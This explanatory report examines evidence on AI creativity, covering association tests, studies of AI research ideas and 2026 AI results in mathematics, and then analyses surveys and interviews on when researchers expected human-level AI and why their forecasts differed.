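In Boden's terms, AlphaGo's move was exploratory creativity, a discovery within the fixed rules of Go. AlphaGo could not have connected Go to anything else, because it was trained only on Go. The move shows that a narrow system can produce a surprising and valuable idea, which counts against treating originality as a sign of AGI. It provides little evidence about whether a narrow system can connect unrelated fields.

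### Language models on association tests

Language models are trained on text about nearly everything, so they are much better placed to connect distant ideas. The simplest way to look for this ability is the Divergent Association Task, in which the test taker names ten nouns as different from one another as possible. A computer scores the nouns using an embedding, a table that represents each word as a long list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. The score is 100 times the average distance between pairs of words, where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers.

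Suppose the answers included *cat*, *dog* and *justice*, with a cosine of 0.7 between *cat* and *dog* and 0.1 between each animal and *justice*. The three distances would be 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Their average is 0.7, which gives a score of 70. Replacing *dog* with *volcano* would raise the score.

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gives average scores of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. A short program that kept adding the most distant word available scored 94.1. Because a program with no ideas could outscore both, the models' small lead over people is weak evidence of creativity. The top-scoring model, GPT-5.4, used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists, so its lists looked imaginative individually but repetitive when read together.

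The same study compared models' test scores with their performance on creative writing, scientific ideas and other open-ended work. Models that scored high on the Remote Associates Test tended to write better stories, but the relationship disappeared after an adjustment for general capability, so in models, at least, solving the cheese puzzle seems to reflect overall ability. No test significantly predicted how much a model's answers to a repeated request would vary.

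Other comparisons of people and machines have produced conflicting results. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) lists experiments won by each side and attributes the conflict to differences in method. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), leading models matched ordinary people at producing chains of associations, but the best people scored slightly higher, with a top score of 0.85 against 0.83.

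*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduced KOMBINE, the closest test to the popular claim. It gives the test taker two things with no known relationship and scores the connections for surprise, originality and usefulness. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that a whale's skin hosts barnacles as a mattress's cover hosts dust mites, and that a vacuum cleaner removes the mites but nothing similar cleans the whale. It then invented a drone that grooms whales. This is analogy as Gentner described it, since the model carried a relation from the mattress to the whale and filled in what was missing.

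The study covered 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra, and 75 people. The people scored below nearly every model on all the tasks. Blending was hardest for both people and models. It required merging two things into a new concept with its own properties, such as a "market colony" made from Adam Smith and bacteria. Models were 10 to 16 percentage points worse at blending than at associations and analogies. Their inventions also overlapped, with one in five sharing at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair.

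These results make it hard to argue that current AI can't join unrelated ideas. But a valid analogy, such as the whale-grooming drone, may still be a bad product. The task measures only whether someone can find a connection, while Swanson had to find one worth testing in a clinical trial.

### Research ideas on paper and in practice

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University, compared research proposals from experts with proposals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote proposals or reviewed them without knowing which were the model's. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.6 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.8, but they considered the model's ideas slightly less feasible. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the model generated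 were distinct.

In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers carried out ideas the Stanford team had randomly assigned them. Each spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell further than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

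This is probably because a strange combination looks promising until somebody discovers what is wrong with it. Experienced researchers discard many ideas before writing one down because they remember similar attempts that failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so these studies don't show how current models would do. But ratings of ideas on paper can be wrong, which is a problem for most tests of machine creativity.

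### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics largely avoids this problem, because a proof either works or doesn't. In February 2026 the mathematician Lauren Williams told the Harvard Gazette, in *When you do the math, humans still rule*, that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap" to problems unlike those already solved. That was reasonable at the time, but results over the following months made it outdated.

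In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) quotes a verdict that AI could now have original and ingenious ideas. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week people had adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture. This reuse is stronger evidence of creativity than the first disproof alone, because it shows that other mathematicians could use the idea.

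On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of a ChatGPT Pro subscription. This was much less than OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, where it ran some 10,000 agents, so sheer quantity of search is a less plausible explanation for the successes.

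Sceptics had a more specific explanation, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Disproving a general statement takes only one case where it fails, and a computer can try a great many cases. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tested this explanation on the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, slightly less than the quarter they made up among human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's release the share was 21%, or 78 of 372, though the two counts presumably overlap.

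djbinder also found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had fallen in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

A proof can still be uninventive. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divided AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* made a similar point and suggested that building new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. Both treat applying known techniques as a limitation, but applying a familiar method where nobody had thought of using it fits Boden's definition of combinational creativity almost word for word. The creativity these critics found missing was closer to the transformational kind.

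*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, collected by Proofs and Prompts (2026), includes a good example of a system linking distant ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. He had used it with Sabine Braun in a paper on curvature. OpenAI's model drew on the trick and the paper in its solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as problems can be. He called the solutions "deeply creative". The model had Sauer's work to learn from, so it didn't invent the link between the fields, but it found two uses for it that the specialists had missed.

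In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution would probably require either a new kind of mathematics or a link between two unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November, and if Tao was right, it should contain one or the other. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code with no ordinary paper, so mathematicians expected to spend months working out its main ideas and which of them came from Claude.

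All of this took place within mathematics. Mathematicians consider ergodic theory and geometry distant fields, but the two share a language and a standard of proof, unlike fish oil and a printing press. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the intelligence behind these proofs generalises poorly, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

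People had also chosen the problems. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that mathematicians first have to decide which conjectures are good. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that after the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. Sauer's example suggests that they were too pessimistic about techniques. Their worry about questions is harder to answer, because a list of solved problems is no evidence about whether a system can pose a good one.

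### The creative spark and the 1911 test

Goertzel told Musser in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. He was judging from his own use of the model, before the October release and the Riemann proof. His claim was already debatable, because OpenAI had introduced Astra with ten solutions to open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. If Goertzel meant that AI cannot make unexpected connections, the mathematics is strong evidence against him. But he may have meant that it doesn't find its own questions or new ways of thinking, and there is much less evidence for or against that.

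The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis had proposed a relevant test. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen because most of the ingredients already existed separately. Einstein had argued that someone in a closed box cannot tell steady acceleration from gravity. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time in a single geometry. Bernhard Riemann had developed the mathematics of curved spaces in the 1850s, without gravity in mind. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein still needed his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, to point him to Riemann's geometry in 1912, and then took three more years to find the right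 equations.

Joining curved geometry to gravity is one of the best examples of bisociation in physics. It was also transformational, because it redefined gravity as a feature of space and time rather than a force. No journal in 1911 listed "how does matter curve spacetime?" as an open problem, so a system would have to come up with the question as well as the answer.

It would be difficult to run the test fairly. A scan of a 1905 paper may include an editor's introduction from 1950, and a few such pages could give the theory away. The researchers' instructions could too, since suggesting geometry would repeat the help Grossmann gave. Far less text survives from before 1911 than laboratories now use for training, so a system might fail because it had too little training text rather than because it lacked creativity. Passing without hints would be very strong evidence of creativity, but failing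 would not show that the system fell short of AGI, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

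## When did surveyed researchers expect human-level AI?

Mainstream AI researchers surveyed between 2012 and 2018 typically gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some year between 2050 and 2065. People at AGI conferences and the general public expected it sooner. But the wording of a question could affect the answers more than the respondents' expertise did. In the best-known survey, researchers' dates for a 50% chance differed by 77 years between two questions about nearly the same event.

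| Survey | When | Who answered | Event | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people in four expert groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | 2061 |
| Same survey | 2016 | A subset of the sample | Every occupation, better and more cheaply (full automation of labour) | 2138 |
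| *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* | 2017 | 200 AI experts | As Müller and Bostrom | 2061 |
| Same survey | 2017 | 101 robotics experts | As Müller and Bostrom | 2065 |
| Same survey | 2017 | 548 lay readers | As Müller and Bostrom | 2039 |
| *High-level machine intelligence* | 2018 | 2,000 US adults | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | 2026 |
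| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 90% of paid tasks, by many systems together | 2043 |
| Same survey | 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 99% of paid tasks, by many systems together | 2068 |

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people and asked by which year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence, assuming that science continued without a major disruption. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The table gives the median for each group.

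| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

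The AGI attendees were the most likely to reply and supplied 42% of the answers. Their median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The mean for all respondents was 2081, because a few people named very distant years.

The medians also leave out everyone who answered "never", which was seven people for the 50% question and 28 for the 90% question. If those 28 were counted as later than any date, the median would fall about 60% of the way through the dated answers instead of halfway. The 2075 figure is therefore probably a little early as a summary of what all 170 people thought.

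Sceptics may have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called the exercise a waste of time. To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from two of the groups and pressed them by email to respond. Three replied. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group's median, which is mildly reassuring, but three answers are too few to settle the matter, and anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus would presumably have refused again.

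### Surveys of mainstream researchers

To get a larger and more representative sample, Katja Grace and her co-authors invited all 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take a survey in May and June 2016. Of these, 352 (21%) responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports their combined forecast as a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. For full automation of labour, the corresponding figures were 20 and 122 years.

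To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, Grace's team left the subject out of the invitation, kept the survey to about 12 minutes and paid a reward. They also compared respondents with a random sample of authors who had not replied. Respondents had spent less time in the field, 8.6 years on average against 11.1, and had fewer citations. The team describes these differences as small, although they are too large to be chance. They probably did little to bias the forecasts, because neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's date for HLMI. The comparison can't detect differences in traits nobody measured, such as enthusiasm for AGI.

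Toby Walsh suspected that the AGI attendees had skewed Müller and Bostrom's results toward early dates. In January and February 2017 he put their definition of human-level AI to authors from two general AI conferences and to robotics specialists. The AI experts gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2061 and the roboticists by 2065, both over a decade later than even Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors. For a 10% chance, the AI experts gave 2035 and the roboticists 2033.

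Walsh's dates look more exact than they are. Respondents could choose only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never", and Walsh estimated the median by drawing a straight line between the two nearest options. For example, if 40% of people had chosen 2050 or earlier and 63% had chosen 2075 or earlier, the line would cross 50% at 2061, which was not an option. The medians for a 90% chance, 2109 for AI experts and 2118 for roboticists, are even less reliable because they fall after the last date offered. It is safer to read both as "after 2100".

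*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* presents the similarity between its results and Walsh's as a sign that the findings hold outside machine learning. That is doubtful, because Walsh's respondents were forecasting a much easier event. If both groups answered according to the definitions they were given, Grace's machine learning researchers were considerably more optimistic than Walsh's experts. Otherwise, the two surveys measured a general feeling about human-level AI, and their careful wording made little difference.

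Another poll from the period looks more sceptical, but it asked about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 replied. Walsh reports that none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. The "more than 25 years" option covered any date after 2041, including Grace's median.

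Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran the survey closest to the date of this snapshot, in the summer of 2018. They approached attendees at random at three conferences and received 164 complete responses: 119 from ICML and IJCAI, two mainstream conferences in Stockholm, and 45 from the Human-Level AI conference in Prague. The median respondent thought existing AI could do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for. The median forecasts were 40% in five years and 60% in ten, though individual answers were spread across the whole range.

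Respondents then estimated how many years it would take for AI to reach higher thresholds. These are the medians for a 50% chance:

| Share of paid tasks | Many systems together | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | not asked |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years |

At 90%, the median respondent expected a single system to match the collection seven and a half years later. At 99%, the medians were the same, although the combined curves were about six years apart. So respondents thought the last few tasks would take much longer than putting many abilities into a single system.

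The answers are slightly inconsistent. Someone whose best guess is that AI will be able to do 60% of tasks in ten years should think it more likely than not that AI will have passed 50% by then, but the median answer was only even odds. The two medians may come from different people, but the discrepancy suggests that the form of the question affected the answers.

Fifteen respondents indicated that AI would never reach 99%, either in one system or in many, by giving dates more than 5,000 years away. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded these answers when calculating dates, as Müller and Bostrom had done with answers of "never".

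### From many answers to one curve

The figure of 45 years for HLMI is not the answer of a typical respondent. Grace's team calculated it in four steps:

1. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100.
2. A computer fitted a smooth curve to the three points. It used the cumulative gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, and picked the member of the family that came closest to the points.
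3. For every future year, the team averaged the heights of all the respondents' curves.
4. The 50% year is the point at which this average curve reaches 50%.

Suppose there are only two respondents. Ana gives a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 66. Ben gives 15, 100 and 332 years for the same probabilities. Their fitted curves and the average look like this:

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
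|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 7% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 41 | 76% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 97% | 50% | 73% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 75% | 87% |

The combined forecast reaches 50% in 41 years. Neither Ana nor Ben predicts that date, and the midpoint of their own 50% dates is 60 years away. The combined date is earlier because Ana's curve rises steeply at first, which raises the average early. Ben's curve contributes most of the later growth.

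Optimists strongly influence the early part of the average. After ten years the combined probability is 18%, and about four-fifths of that comes from Ana. Something similar seems to have happened in the real survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the plain medians behind the published curve. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI within ten years gave a median of 1%, and those asked when the chance would reach 10% gave a median of 15 years. The combined forecast of a 10% chance within nine years therefore came largely from a minority with much earlier dates.

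A fitted gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent somebody who thinks there is a real chance that HLMI will never arrive. It also extrapolates beyond the last point a respondent gave, which matters most for full automation of labour. Half of the people who considered it gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, and their median probability at 50 years was 3%. The curve had to continue from there to 50%, so the figure of 122 years depends partly on the shape of the gamma distribution.

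Taking medians reduces the influence of extreme answers. Müller and Bostrom took the median of everyone's 50% years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted gamma curves but took their median height for each year instead of the average. The choice of method can make a large difference when opinions vary widely. For a single system able to do 99% of paid tasks, their respondents' median 50% date was 50 years away, while the mean was 106 years away.

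### Years for probabilities, or probabilities for years

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. Grace's team expected one and designed the survey to detect it. They gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). They gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). The two versions collect different points on the same curve of probability over time, so they should lead to the same forecast.

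Researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. When respondents were given a probability of 50% and asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be that likely, the median answer was 40 years away. When they were asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was only 30%, according to AI Impacts. Questions about specific tasks and jobs showed a similar difference. The median date for a 50% chance of automating surgeons' work was 30 years away when respondents were given probabilities and 50 years away when they were given years.

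*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* estimates the size of this effect with a regression that adjusts for region, gender, seniority and citations. Respondents asked to name years put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI about 29% closer than respondents asked to give probabilities. The same group found this pattern again in surveys after 2016.

Psychologists had already documented this kind of difference, but nobody knew which version gave better forecasts, and the team averaged the two. One plausible cause is that respondents asked for the year of a 90% chance have to name one even if they doubt the chance will ever get that high, and they may not pick a year far enough in the future. When asked for the probability by a given year, they can easily express that doubt with a low answer such as "2%".

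The effect also matters for comparing surveys. Müller and Bostrom, like Walsh, gave respondents only fixed probabilities and asked for years, which tends to produce earlier dates. If they had given years and asked for probabilities instead, their 50% years would probably have been later.

### Every task, or every job

The larger framing effect was the gap between HLMI and full automation of labour. By definition, full automation should come no later than HLMI, but the plain medians from AI Impacts go strongly the other way:

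| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 50 years (40 for HLMI, because of a typing error) | 30% | 3% |

At 20 years the two medians differ by a factor of a thousand. The median estimate for automating the job of AI researcher is also odd. Respondents put a 50% chance of this 50 years away, ten years after HLMI, even though HLMI means that machines can do all the tasks that make up AI research.

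The questions about full automation came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen, before giving a date for all occupations. Someone who has just imagined how a machine would do the hardest job they can think of is likely to be more cautious than someone who is asked about "every task" and answers immediately.

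Nobody has tested that explanation directly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported gaps of more than 60 years in all three of the group's surveys and said they did not know the cause. They suggested that respondents might see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. They also noted that respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. That instruction would lead respondents to expect HLMI somewhat sooner, but it could explain most of the gap only if they thought a catastrophe was very likely.

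It isn't clear which answer deserves more weight. People who think about particular jobs notice obstacles that they would miss when answering an abstract question, which is a reason to prefer the later date. But people who focus on the hardest occupation may overestimate how long everything else will take. In 2018 a journalist could honestly have reported from the same survey either that experts expected machines to overtake people at everything by 2061, or that they didn't expect it until well into the 22nd century.

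### Who was asked

Forecasts differed more by where respondents had studied than by how senior they were. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with degrees from North America. The gap was wider between those who had studied in China (28 years) and the United States (76 years), the two countries with the most respondents. Many of the Asian graduates were working elsewhere by the time of the survey, so the figures don't compare Asian laboratories with American ones.

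The gap was much smaller for concrete, near-term events. Both groups expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years. The forecasts for surgeons were 31 and 41 years, and those for full automation of labour were 104 and 169 years. This suggests that the groups agreed fairly well about what AI could soon do but differed about the distant future.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recorded where people lived instead of where they had studied, and the pattern was reversed. After adjusting for occupation, gender and conference, they found that North American residents gave dates 34% to 46% closer than Asian residents did, depending on the threshold. The sample was small and the estimates are imprecise, but if the difference in Grace's survey was real, it seems to have more to do with education or background than with where people currently work.

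Interest in AGI made a more consistent difference to forecasts. In AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), 21 attendees of a 2009 AGI conference gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of a machine that could pass a Turing test. In 2011, nearly half of the 60 people in AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* thought AGI would appear before 2030. The audience at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, which included many prominent researchers, was more sceptical. In votes that Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, 41% of 123 voters said machines would take more than 50 years to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

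A poll at an AGI conference can't show what AI researchers in general believed, because people who think AGI is close have more reason to attend than people who think it is impossible. But that doesn't show which side was wrong. AGI researchers had thought about the question more than most of their colleagues, which might have made their forecasts better.

The public was the most optimistic group. Walsh recruited his lay respondents through an article about an AI program that had beaten professional poker players, published on The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Most of the site's readers had a degree, and those who followed the link to the survey were probably interested in AI. Their median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2039, 22 years earlier than that of the AI experts who answered the same question. For a 90% chance, their median was 2060, about half a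 century earlier than the experts'.

In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford used the survey firm YouGov to ask a similar question of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. In *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using Grace's method and calculated a 50% chance by 2026. The survey didn't ask about any year before 2028, so that estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curves between 2018 and 2028. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were a little more cautious, with a median of 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068.

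Part of the difference between the American public and the experts must come from Zhang and Dafoe's less demanding definition. They doubted that this explained much, partly because, they said, a 2017 pilot survey using Grace's definition had given similar results. But the wording they quote from the pilot describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is far less demanding than Grace's definition. Walsh's survey is better evidence that the public really was more optimistic, because his lay readers and experts answered the same question. The question format can't explain the Americans' earlier dates either, because Zhang and Dafoe fixed the years and asked for probabilities, which had made the experts' dates later.

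### The Prague poll

The most widely repeated figures of 2018 came from a much less careful poll. GoodAI and SingularityNET, two companies trying to build AGI, surveyed attendees of the Human-Level AI conference in Prague that August. Robitzski reported that 37% of respondents thought people would create human-level AI within ten years, 28% thought it would take 20 years and 2% thought it would never exist.

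Those figures add up to 67%, so a third of the answers are missing. The missing respondents may have chosen later dates, very early ones, or "don't know". If everyone gave a date or said never, the median respondent must have expected human-level AI within about 20 years, because 65% chose one of the two reported periods. But the reported figures don't show whether the median falls in the first decade or the second, or whether a sizeable minority thought AGI was a century away.

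Outlets also worded the largest group's answer differently. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) put the group at nearly 40% and gave its answer as five to ten years, where Robitzski had written "within 10 years". If the poll had a separate option for less than five years, Robitzski's wording would also cover people outside this group. GoodAI's Olga Afanasjeva used the five-to-ten-year wording during the conference, when she told Velinger that over 40% had chosen it so far, which makes Future Timeline's version more likely to be the original. The share then fell as more people answered.

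GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* puts attendance at over 500, but neither Robitzski nor Future Timeline states how many people took the poll. Attendees chose whether to take part, and answered online. Both companies had an interest in the result, because a near date for AGI makes a company working on it look more attractive to investors and recruits. They chose which answers to publicise, though their interest doesn't mean that they tampered with any.

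In *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018), GoodAI called the poll a "practice survey" for a planned worldwide study of public opinion and asked readers for ideas. SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel went further, telling Future Timeline that the results suggested "an increasing number of experts" thought machines might surpass people much sooner than commonly believed. A single poll can't show an increase. The nearest earlier comparison is the 2011 conference, where nearly half expected AGI within 19 years, while about 65% in Prague expected it within 20. The difference is consistent with growing optimism among people interested in AGI, but the Prague conference also included two other research communities, and the questions may have differed.

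Gruetzemacher's survey provides a check on the poll because it sampled the same conference with a more careful method. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) reports that Prague attendees gave a median of 15 years until a 50% chance of automating 90% of paid tasks, compared with 25 years for the whole sample. In the regression from the paper's earlier version, Prague attendees gave dates roughly half as far away as people at the two Stockholm conferences, for both the 90% and 99% thresholds. They also gave narrower ranges, so they were more confident in their forecasts.

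The optimism in the poll was therefore probably real, but specific to that audience. Even this audience's 15-year estimate was for AI that could do 90% of tasks, which is short of human-level AI by most definitions, so the careful survey also suggests that the five-to-ten-year answer was early for the conference as a whole. Attendees of all three conferences made similar estimates of how many tasks AI could take over by 2028, and disagreed only about how long the rest would take.

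## Why did leading researchers disagree so widely?

Leading researchers disagreed about how near AGI was mainly because they had different views of how much was missing. Some thought existing methods needed only more computing power or better engineering, while others thought AGI depended on ideas that nobody had yet had. Researchers who gave dates were also often predicting different kinds of machine.

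### Eighteen guesses

Between February and August 2018 Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI for *Architects of Intelligence*, which Packt published that November. He asked each of them for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Five declined to guess. The other 18 answered:

2029, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two), 2118 (three), 2168 (two), 2188, 2200

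The mean guess is 2099, 81 years after 2018. The median is 2093, halfway between the ninth and tenth guesses of 2088 and 2098. Neither figure describes the group well, because four people expected human-level AI by 2040 and nobody chose a year between 2040 and 2068. The four early guesses average 2036, and the other fourteen average 2118.

The dates are less exact than they look. Thirteen of the 18 are a whole number of decades after 2018, so the three people who chose 2118 probably just meant "a century".

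Only two people let Ford publish their names with their guesses. Ray Kurzweil, then at Google, gave the earliest date, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave the latest. Ford told The Verge (2018) that younger researchers were probably more optimistic, because people who have worked on a problem for decades become discouraged. The two named guesses don't fit that pattern, since Kurzweil was 70 and gave an earlier date than Brooks, who was 63.

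Ford's question didn't define human-level AI, and Kurzweil and Brooks had different standards for it. Kurzweil had bet $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test lasting several hours by 2029, and he thought passing would require the full range of human intelligence. Brooks thought a machine equivalent to a person would have to know that people exist, remember what happened yesterday and make progress towards long-term goals. A machine might well pass Kurzweil's test years before it met Brooks's standard.

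Opinions at the Prague conference that August varied just as much, although answers to its poll had leaned towards early dates. Robitzski collected both considered views and answers from a light-hearted final round in which speakers had to name a date.

| Speaker | Considered view | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Marek Rosa, GoodAI | "it can happen any day" | Ten years |
| Ben Goertzel, SingularityNET | Less than ten years | 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday (a joke) |
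| John Langford, Microsoft | Within his lifetime, if he is lucky | Maybe 20 years |
| Tomas Mikolov | None reported | 50 years |
| Kenneth Stanley, Uber AI Labs | None reported | Between 20 and 2,000 years |
| Irakli Beridze, United Nations | No sign that AGI is near, and it may never come | None reported |

Rosa's two answers are compatible. If a breakthrough had the same chance of happening every day, about one in 5,300, it could happen tomorrow and still have only even odds of happening within ten years. Stanley's hundredfold range was probably the most candid answer, but it was too wide to plan around.

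### Were the parts already there?

Goertzel's optimism rested on the view that researchers already had the core algorithms and needed to connect them differently. In 2018 he set out four steps to human-level AGI:

1. Make different kinds of algorithm cooperate closely, so that one can help when another gets stuck.
2. Join neural networks, which are good at perception and movement, to logic-based systems, which are good at abstract reasoning.
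3. Give the system a body, so that it can get a sense of human life.
4. Have the system learn how to learn, by applying its methods to its own performance.

He thought that none of the four steps was simple, but that all of them might be possible within five to ten years. Most of what he proposed was engineering, which is easier to schedule than discovery.

But combining the parts could require a new idea. Langford said in Prague that planning on its own was pretty well solved, but planning that works with machine learning was not. A researcher can have a good planner and a good learner without knowing how to make the planner use what the learner has learned. The fourth step was also an open research problem, so "we have the algorithms" was an optimistic description. Goertzel had a commercial reason for optimism, because SingularityNET's business was connecting other people's AI programs.

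### Exponential growth

Kurzweil thought people who expected AGI to take a century were "thinking linearly". His favourite example was the Human Genome Project. After seven years it had read 1% of the genome, and critics concluded that the whole job would take 700 years. But the amount read was doubling every year, and 1% is only seven doublings from 100%. The project finished seven years later. He also blamed "engineer's pessimism", the habit of assuming that a whole field will advance as slowly as the difficult problem one is working on.

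Geneticists knew how long the genome was, while nobody knew what fraction of AGI was finished. This difference matters less than it seems if progress doubles every year, because a field that is 1% of the way there needs about seven years and one that is 0.01% of the way there needs about 13.

The weaker assumption is that ability grows in proportion to whatever is doubling. If each equal improvement in a system required ten times as much computing power as the one before, a tenfold increase in computing power each year would produce only linear progress, and the critics would be right to extrapolate as they do.

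Ford asked whether AGI also needed conceptual breakthroughs. Kurzweil replied that software improves exponentially too, and cited a White House advisory study that, by his account, found larger gains from software than from hardware on a dozen classical problems. Those gains were faster solutions to problems that people could already solve, so they are not good evidence about problems that nobody can solve.

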